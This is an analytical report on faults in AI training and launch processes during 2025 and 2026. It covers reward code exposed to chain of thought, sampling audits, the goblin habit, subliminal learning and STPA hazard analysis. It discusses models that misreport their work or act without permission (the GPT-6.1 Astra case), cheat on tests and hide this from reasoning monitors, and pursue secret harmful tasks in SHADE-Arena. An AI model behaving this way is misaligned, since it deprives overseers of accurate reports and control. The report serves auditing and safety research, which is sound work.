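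We have much less reason to expect the same pattern inside a trained model. In ordinary code, a fault often takes effect only when an explicit condition is met, such as "if altitude is 0 and flow is below 2.2", and programmers rarely write conditions with many parts. A model's parameters contain no such lines, and because of entanglement, a change to training can slightly alter the model's response to almost anything. Training changes also tend to change how often a behaviour occurs, whereas the NIST studies counted failures that either occurred or did not.

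Small changes can add up to harm without any statistical interaction between them. Suppose ten changes each raise the rate of sycophancy by 1.5 percentage points, and the company approves any change that adds less than 2. All ten pass, and the rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though the interaction effect for every pair is zero. A developer therefore needs a limit on the total increase as well as on each change, and pairwise testing can't replace that limit.

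### More failures in 2026

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered complaints about Claude's performance on 14 April. Nine days later, and seven months after its first postmortem, Anthropic published a second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had again found three changes that affected different users at different times, and their combined effect had again looked like broad, inconsistent decline.

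One of the changes was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code's models reasoned by default, because long waits made the program appear frozen. In its tests, shorter reasoning had made results slightly worse and delays much shorter. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

The other two changes involve interactions more directly. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says the bug was at the intersection of Claude Code's management of conversation history, the interface through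 which programs call the model, and the model's extended reasoning.

Two unrelated changes also hid this bug from the engineers. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It later had its automated code reviewer examine the faulty change again, with access to the related code repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, which Opus 4.6 missed. This test covered only one known bug, but Anthropic has begun giving its reviewer code from additional repositories, which should help it check both sides of an interface.

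The last change was a system prompt instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic released it on 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made Claude worse at coding. The engineers found this by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

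Anthropic seems to have learned some of the lessons of 2025. It says it could immediately rule out its serving infrastructure, the source of the earlier bugs. But its evaluations and internal use again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, which this time came from faults in the product built around the model. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers use, and it will roll out changes more gradually if they might make the model less capable.

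In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception, so in this case it kept its word. The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep the harder part of the promise, which was to stop a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers are uneasy.

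The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it from getting lazy when it hits an obstacle. If training against laziness also made the model overstep, a team that measured only laziness would have reported a success.

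## Faults carried through shared training data and reward code, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic ended most of the incidents in their postmortems by undoing a change. A fault in training material is harder to undo because developers reuse the material for later models.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in training environments. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them (such as a simulated desktop), and the reward code that scores each attempt, or episode. A good environment takes a lot of work to build, so a company may train several models in the same one, and many environments may share pieces of reward code. Developers also often begin a new model's post-training by having it imitate transcripts, the stored records of what older models wrote and did. A fault in reward code can therefore affect every model that trains with it,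 and a later model can pick up the resulting habit by imitation even after someone has repaired the code.

### Reward code that could read the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is useful to anyone looking for misbehaviour. OpenAI had a second model monitor an agent's reasoning and actions on programming tasks, and found that the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests that the agent's code had to pass.

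A model's chain of thought is much weaker evidence if training has taught the model what to write there, so both companies had a policy of not scoring it. In a December change to the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its training had broken this rule. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected customers. The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure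 only for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already reported a separate and much smaller error in February. The reward signal took the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Opus 4.6 had both errors, but its system card described only the smaller one.

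Also in February, Anthropic wrote in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that its training gave models no direct incentive to make their reasoning look a particular way. The April report contains almost the same sentence, with "generally" added. The February sentence was part of a safety argument, but Anthropic apparently had no reliable way to check whether it was true of every environment.

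This comes close to an interaction failure. The reward code may have scored the finished work correctly, and a monitor that reads reasoning may have worked as its makers intended. But the makers of such a monitor assume that training did not reward or penalize the reasoning. If each environment's specification said that reward code must not receive the reasoning, then checking any one environment against its specification would have exposed the error, as it would have exposed the Mars orbiter's unit error. If the rule existed only as company policy, an environment could pass all its own tests and still break the rule.

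### Why later evidence becomes weaker

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of episodes and admits it in its reasoning 80% of the time, so a monitor flags 8% of episodes. Reward code that can read the admissions gives those episodes a lower score. After more training, the monitor flags only 0.8%. The model could, for example, be cheating in only 1% of episodes and still admitting it 80% of the time, or still cheating in 10% and admitting it only 8% of the time.

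| | Cheats | Admits it when cheating | Monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| After, if the model mostly stopped cheating | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| After, if the model mostly stopped admitting it | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |

A model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by hiding its cheating, and if it hides the cheating, it also keeps whatever reward the cheating earned. Someone who saw only the monitor's results could not tell which the model had done.

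In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In February, Anthropic suggested that the drop might be due to early training on older models' reasoning and to the newer models' occasional habit of writing out their thinking in answers to users. It did not mention the larger exposure error, so outside readers were unaware of a possible cause, though the error may have contributed little or nothing.

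Exposing a model's reasoning to the reward code does not always change the reward. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score with or without the reasoning. But Anthropic says the reward code sometimes included preference models, which score how good an answer is, and one of these could easily give a lower score to an episode whose reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat. The company does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

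Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did no worse at mathematics when paraphrases replaced its reasoning text, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that left something out of its reasoning text would also pass the test.

### Was Anthropic's process inadequate?

The main public criticism is *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. CoT stands for chain of thought. Redwood counts three incidents: the two errors and an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4, which it attributes to unclear priorities about whether to protect the reasoning. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the smaller error in Opus 4.6. It also warns that similar mistakes could be fatal with more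 powerful models and will become more likely as companies hand development work to AI.

Redwood labels its account of the cause as wild speculation. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If this is right, it is another enforcement gap. Anthropic has described the cause only as a technical error. Redwood also estimates that it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable check. Outsiders who have not worked with the code could easily underestimate both.

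Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for inconsistencies between prompts and rewards and for ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly, and it fixed many problems. These checks either did not cover the reward code's inputs or missed the fault.

The damage was arguably limited. Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview posed very low risk relied little on the model's reasoning text. The company wrote that monitoring the reasoning does not reliably detect whether a model is attempting harm, and it relied instead on evidence such as its monitoring of training, its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models. It did make a weaker claim, that the model probably could not do complicated step-by-step thinking without showing it in the text. Redwood accepts that protecting the reasoning was not one of Anthropic's top priorities, and does not regard the incidents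 as typical of the company's safety work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models leave things out of their reasoning. He suspects that the models do not separate thinking from answering very sharply, so training on the answers also shapes the thinking.

These points do not answer the charge of inadequate process, which concerns whether Anthropic could know that its training followed the plan. Anthropic partly agrees with the charge. It said the errors it had found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

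Redwood had praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its reward signals away from the reasoning, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models as affected. A new automated system had found the problem by searching past training runs. OpenAI saw no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Both companies had a rule against this, but the training of several released models broke it, so an auditor should ask for evidence that such a rule is enforced.

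### How many episodes must an auditor read?

Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random episodes contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 8% of episodes, an auditor who samples 100 episodes would expect to see about eight examples and has about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing none. Sampling 36 episodes would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

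Rare faults are much harder to find by sampling. If a fault affects 0.01% of episodes, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 samples (solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05). A program could search that many records, but a person could not read them in any reasonable time. Anthropic's smaller error was even rarer than the fault in this example.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises the fault. As Redwood points out, this requires knowing that reward code was not supposed to see the reasoning. An inspector who did not know that could read all eight faulty episodes and find nothing wrong.

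Every episode from one environment goes through the same reward code, so faults come in clusters and a sample of episodes can be less informative than it looks. Suppose 8% of a company's environments are faulty, all environments are the same size, and an auditor saves time by reading ten episodes from each of ten environments. The auditor has made ten independent checks rather than 100, and the chance of missing the fault is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%.

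Clustering becomes an advantage if the auditor samples each type of task separately. Suppose a company has 400 types, and a fault affects only one of them, which makes up 0.01% of all episodes. If every episode of that type has the fault, reading one episode of each type will find it. If only half of them do, reading five episodes of each type has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of including a faulty one. That takes 2,000 samples, compared with about 30,000 for a slightly lower chance under simple random sampling.

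This approach suits Anthropic's smaller error, which occurred in one kind of task, but the task types have to be narrow. If those long reports made up 1% of a broad "writing" type, five samples of that type would miss them about 95% of the time. The auditor should also sample late training separately, because the error was more common there and Redwood thinks it could have affected behaviour even though it was rare.

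Sampling by type also helps before training begins, when, as Redwood notes, a developer may not yet have a representative sample of its environments. The developer can still run each new environment a few times and read what the reward code receives, without knowing how heavily training will use that environment.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also proposed a test that a company can automate. The tester takes a stored episode, changes the reasoning text but not the answer or actions, and runs the reward code again. The score should stay the same if the reward code has no access to the reasoning, so a change larger than the code's normal variation means that some of the reasoning is reaching it.

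When another language model does the scoring, it may grade the same episode differently each time, and this normal variation can obscure a real shift. Suppose its scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, and seeing the reasoning lowers the average by 0.1. If the tester grades each version 200 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05, so the shift is only just large enough to distinguish from normal variation.

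A grader that receives the reasoning might give the same score after a harmless rewording but a very different one if the replacement text says "I'll fake this result". The tester should therefore include admissions of cheating as well as neutral changes. The tester can also put an unusual string of characters in the reasoning and search for it in the reward code's input. This shows whether the reward code receives the reasoning, even when the score does not change, but not whether that affected training.

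OpenAI used a related comparison to estimate the damage from accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. OpenAI's measure of how well people or models can monitor the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and did not change when OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant.

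Redwood said this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It still worried that the faulty grader could have had a small effect in the episodes that matter. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only there, the penalty would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (the review gives ten times that figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The average scores would barely differ, but in a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this sort at perhaps 3%.

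OpenAI answered part of this with experiments in which a similar
 amount of training, and usually more, did not change various features of the reasoning. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the features OpenAI had tested, but rare admissions of bad goals might respond differently to training. An auditor could plant such admissions in otherwise ordinary episodes and run the altered-reasoning test on them.

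### How goblins spread

A reward based only on the answers can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed but was not especially alarmed. Staff looked for the cause after the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

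OpenAI found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" from the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher.

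This signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many examples containing these words in the data that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers that mention goblins, the model writes more of them, and developers train it further on some of those answers, which strengthens the habit.

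An auditor who checked only the Nerdy personality might well have found nothing wrong, since the model was being playful, as intended. The goblins did little harm, but a reward that accidentally favoured flattery or overconfidence could spread those habits in the same way, and they would be harder to notice.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

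There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged the habit, but the explanation for its spread is less certain because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward or without the reused examples. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from imitation and how much from its own reinforcement learning.

### A trait that passes through a filter

OpenAI could filter out mentions of goblins once it knew which words to look for. But Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can sometimes pass between models through data that contains no recognisable sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

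In the basic experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. The researchers trained a "student" model on the remaining answers and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. This happened when both models had started from the same base model (the version before this extra training), but not when their base models differed.

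One explanation is a form of entanglement, in which the instruction to love cats slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses. A student with the same starting parameters may learn to copy those digits through changes that also make it favour cats. The numbers would pass any reasonable inspection, and the student was fine before it trained on them. If the trait were harmful, this would be a clear interaction failure, because only the combination causes the problem.

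Later work casts doubt on how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect mainly in two small open models. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called rank. A preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

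The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen, its real name.

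Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behaviour. Results from small models suggest that this should reassure developers who train all of a model's parameters. But an auditor who tests a LoRA-trained model with a different prompt could find no trace of a trait that customers would see every day. The original experiments also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The researchers trained these models through a service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same explanation applies to them.

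### What lineage records would have to hold

Lineage records would help with all three problems, but they would need more detail than usual.

| Problem | What the record would have to hold | What an auditor could look up |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed reasoning | Every field that each version of the reward code received, and the models and training stages that used it | Any reward code that received reasoning text, and every model it affected |
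| Goblins | For each reused output, the model and system prompt that produced it and the reward signals behind that model's training | How much of GPT-5.5's data came from models trained with the Nerdy reward |
| Subliminal learning | For each generated dataset, the teacher's instructions and base model, plus the student's base model, training method and prompt | Any data from a teacher with an unwanted trait and the same base model as the student |

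In the exposed-reasoning case, a program could check the record and raise an alarm before training. In the goblin case, the record alone would not have shown that the reward favoured creatures, because someone still had to compare the scores. Once OpenAI knew, however, it could have used the record to trace the affected examples directly instead of searching for words. Word filters are a crude substitute, since OpenAI's search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and most of the uses of "frog" it found were legitimate.

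For subliminal learning, the record is more important, because an auditor cannot find the trait by reading the data. The record would have to include the teacher's system prompt, which does not appear in the filtered numbers. An auditor could use the record to decide which datasets to suspect, but only an experiment could show whether the trait had passed to the student.

These records also have to go back several generations. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcript-based data had also passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Fixing the current reward code does not remove any habits inherited this way. Redwood is concerned that such flaws will be hard to fix in later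 models.

A company can keep such a history for its own models. This is harder when another developer's models wrote the text, as may be the case in a collection like the K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The company can record which model wrote each document, but it may be unable to find out what reward code that model was trained with.

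## Hazard analysis applied to AI development, 2025 to 2026

Lineage records are most useful once someone knows which fault to trace. Engineers use hazard analysis earlier, to work out what could go wrong with a system, ideally before they build it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a harm and works back to the decisions and commands that could lead to it, whereas FMEA starts from the failure of a part. STPA builds on Leveson's STAMP theory, and engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry already use it. In 2025 and 2026, a few researchers tried it on advanced AI.

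The main guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), which describes four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and write scenarios that explain them. The invented example below applies these steps to an AI company's decision on whether to approve the launch of a model update.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

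A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The invented company names two:

- **L-1:** Users come to harm by acting on the model's answers.
- **L-2:** Customers lose trust in the company.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. The company lists two of these as well, and each could lead to both losses:

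- **H-1:** The live service runs a model that misbehaves more often than the company's limits allow.
- **H-2:** The live service keeps running a model with a serious known fault after a repair is ready.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to mention components or causes at this stage. "The sycophancy test is broken" would be a poor hazard statement because it would draw attention to one test and away from the other ways a bad model could reach users. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which leaves open what counts as unsafe. H-1 does not contain the word, but it is useful only if the company has set limits.

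Restating a hazard as something that must not happen gives a constraint, such as "the live service must not run a model that misbehaves more often than the limits allow". A further constraint is that if the service does run such a model, the company must notice and replace it.

The control structure is a diagram of who directs whom, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the example, executives set the launch policy, a launch group applies it, and release engineers install whatever the group approves. The relevant part here is the loop of commands and feedback around the launch group.

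| Part of the loop | In the example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The launch group |
| Control action | Approve the launch of a model update |
| Controlled process | The live service, including the engineers who install new versions |
| Feedback | Evaluation results, testers' comments and users' complaints |
| Process model | What the group believes about how the new version behaves |
| Decision rule | Approve if the update passes every required test |

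The diagram shows which channels exist, but analysts do not assume that anyone obeys the commands or that the feedback is accurate. To look for missing feedback, they ask what a controller would need to know to carry out each of its responsibilities. For example, the launch group is supposed to keep sycophantic models away from users, so it needs to know how sycophantic this version is. If nobody sends it that measurement, the analysts have found a gap before considering any specific accident.

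### Five unsafe approvals

An unsafe control action is one that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four types: failing to provide a needed action; providing an action that causes a hazard; providing an action too early, too late or in the wrong order; and stopping an action too soon or continuing it too long. Where an action has a size, the analysts also consider whether it could be too large or too small.

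| Type | Unsafe control action | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The launch group does not approve an update that repairs a serious fault in the live model (H-2) | How long did recent safety repairs wait for approval, and who could have speeded them up? |
| Provided | The group approves an update when the combined model is more sycophantic than the limit allows (H-1) | Who measured sycophancy on this exact version, and what was the result? |
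| Provided, but too large | The group approves release to all users at once when the model misbehaves in long conversations, which nobody has tested (H-1) | What evidence supported a release of this size? |
| Too early | The group approves the update before evaluators have tested the final combined version, which exceeds a limit (H-1) | Do the test records name the version that went live, and are they older than the approval? |
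| Continued too long | The approval stays in force after a new system prompt has pushed the model over a limit (H-1) | Which later changes cancel an approval, and who watches for them? |

The last row treats approval as a standing permission. If approval were a single act, the row's type would not apply, and the same concern would appear as a failure to withdraw the update. The row covers configuration drift, which auditors would miss if they reviewed only the launch meeting.

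Analysts describe the true state of the system in each entry and consider the controller's beliefs in the next step. They keep an entry even when a safeguard exists. The company may be able to restore the old model within a day, but it still does not want to approve a bad one, and the safeguard might not work.

Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, but a finished table can still be incomplete because the analysts have to think of the contexts themselves. An analyst who had never heard of sycophancy could fill in every column and leave it out.

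### From an unsafe approval to a loss scenario

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would happen. The controller may break down, follow a bad decision rule, receive a bad order from another controller, or have false beliefs about the process. False beliefs can come from feedback that is wrong, late or missing, or from correct feedback that the controller misunderstands. Analysts start from the unsafe action and work backwards through these possibilities. For the second row of the table, they might write this:

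> Three training teams each submit a change that passes its own tests. Engineers combine the changes, and the resulting model is more sycophantic than the limit allows. The evaluators run every required test, but none measures sycophancy, because the evaluators and the team that designs the reward signals each think the other measures it. The launch group sees that the model has passed every test and concludes that its behaviour has not got worse. Two testers have said that the model seems too eager to please, but the decision rule gives their comments no weight. The group approves the update, and the live service runs a model that exceeds the limit (H-1).

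The auditor then asks which test measured each behaviour that should block a launch, and how the launch group interprets a missing result. In response, the company could name an owner for each behaviour and treat a missing result as a failed test.

This scenario resembles the GPT-4o launch, where the metrics were good but some testers were uneasy. The scenario is easy to write knowing that history, so it does not show that STPA would have predicted the incident.

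Analysts also look for cases where the controller makes the right decision but something goes wrong afterwards. The launch group might approve a version that passed every test, but the release software might then install a compressed copy that nobody tested. An auditor can check for this by comparing the model on the servers with the one in the approval record.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), presented at a conference for reliability engineers, examines why an engineer might not restore the previous version of a service that is returning errors. In one scenario, two teams share responsibility for responding to alerts, and each expects the other to do it. In another, the engineer gives the order, but the old version cannot start because someone has switched off a service it needs. AI companies also rely on being able to restore an earlier model, so an auditor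 should ask when they last tried to do so.

The training team received a correct harm score but misunderstood it, which the handbook lists as a cause of false beliefs. An analyst using the method who included both teams in the diagram would have had a reason to ask each what the score meant. If the diagram had shown only a "data pipeline" box, the analyst might never have asked.

### STECA and FRAM

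STPA works best when the analysts know who controls what, but an outside auditor may have only a company's published policies. Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) starts from a document that describes how an organisation intends to run a system. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

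The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is used to find out what happens when several everyday work activities vary at once, each within its normal range. The analyst describes each activity by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits, and links activities wherever the output of one affects another. For example, the evaluators might finish a day late, the launch group might read only the summary, and the release engineers might shorten the trial period to keep to the schedule. None of these would be unusual in a busy week, but together they could let a fault reach every user with almost no checking.

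In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to one scenario, an AI coding agent working inside a generic AI company. They built the scenario from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

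| Method | What it examined | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | The published plan for governing the agent | Some responsibilities have no named owner, and the rules for expanding the agent's use are clearer than the rules for cutting it back |
| STPA | The company's control structure | People can make the right decision too late, because information or approval arrives slowly |
| FRAM | How the work might vary from day to day | Several safeguards can weaken together under the same pressures, or stop matching the agent when the company upgrades its model |

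The STECA analysis identified about 50 points where the published plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Outsiders cannot verify how a company handles these points, and it may well have filled the gaps internally. An auditor with access could take the list to the company and ask who holds each responsibility.

The FRAM results are more speculative. The method relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit a model that deliberately works against its safeguards. An auditor could look for gradual weakening of the access rules by counting the exceptions and checking how old they are, which a policy document would not show.

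Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, though they ran the three in parallel and did not test the order. They had already ruled out FMEA because they considered it less suited to analyzing interactions. Their comparison shows that the three methods find different kinds of problems, but it does not show that any of them finds more real problems than FMEA would. Nobody has yet checked the findings against a company's records.

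*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for the later steps of STPA. For each part of a simple control loop, in which people control a system containing AI, it lists characteristics of AI that could make that part fail. For example, the AI may process information much faster than its human controllers, or be so valuable that an organisation comes to depend on it. In the launch example, such dependence could make the company hesitate to withdraw a faulty update because customers have built products on it.

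These prompts could help a team that knows STPA but has little experience with AI. But Barrett and colleagues considered only systems already in operation, so the list does not cover training or launch decisions. They did not compare it with other approaches, and they say no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

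### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. Such a test is especially convincing because the analysts can't rely on hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations without giving the designs or results of these studies.

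Other comparisons are less one-sided. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through the failures that could cause it. Participants using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA and 21% more effective than those using fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users, which goes against the claim that STPA costs less. Participants did not rate any method significantly easier to understand or use than the others.

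The advantage over FMEA had a p-value of 0.021: if the methods were equally effective, a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. There were three such comparisons for effectiveness alone. Unless the published p-value is already corrected for this, a strict correction would triple it to 0.063, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The extra time also complicates the result, since people who spend longer on an analysis may find more with any method.

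Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's collision-avoidance system. This also makes a large general advantage of one method over the other less likely, though both studies are compatible with a smaller advantage. Neither study was about AI model development, where decisions are spread over more teams and the parts are harder to specify.

DeepSTPA, a 2023 version of STPA for machine learning, comes closer. It covers the development process as well as the finished system. It identified hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, which introduced the method, calls this result unsurprising, because a model with more control actions gives analysts more places to look for hazards. Any comparison that counts hazards therefore needs caution, because a longer list may come from a more detailed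 diagram and may not be a better list.

### Google's trials

Google first used STPA in 2020, and its engineers have published the fullest account of using the method in large software systems. Mylius describes a 2021 pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google said that finding the defects they identified earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

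*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) uses a 2021 outage to explain the method. A Google program reduced a service's allowance of computing resources when the service consistently used less than it was allowed. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new allowance below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could object, but no one received a warning about it, and the cut eventually caused a significant outage.

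Engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting allowances and paid less attention to the figures that went into it. STPA leads analysts to those figures because every loop they draw includes feedback. The case illustrates the reasoning well, but explaining a known outage is weak evidence that the method would have predicted it.

A case from Google Maps is better evidence, because engineers found the flaw before it caused an incident. Klein and colleagues describe a system that received lists of closed roads from an outside supplier, compared each new list with the previous one, and sent only the differences to Google Maps. Suppose 25th Street first appears on today's list, but the instruction to close it never takes effect on the map. Tomorrow the street is on both lists, so the system finds no difference and never resends the instruction, and drivers continue to see an open road.

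Klein and colleagues stress that every component operated as designed. The program was written on the assumption that the previous list matched the map, and it received no feedback to the contrary. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, compared with an estimate of months to deal with the flaw after launch. An FMEA could have found the same flaw if it had included a row for an instruction that does not take effect. Google did not report having a second team review the design with another method, so the case does not show how much STPA added to careful review.

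Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis of a Google system took engineer-weeks and that together the analyses uncovered hundreds of scenarios, many of which Google then fixed or planned to fix. They don't say how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage or how many the engineers already knew about. The trials do show that a large software company considers the method worth the engineering time, and that it can work on systems with no moving parts.

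### What it costs and who can do it

Much of the effort goes into learning the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop on control structures was too short for people to become skilled at drawing them. The seven participants in the first class each modelled a different software system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about all seven to give useful advice. Choosing the right level of detail was another major difficulty, because a diagram with too few boxes hides important handoffs and one with too many makes the analysis impossible to finish. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes.

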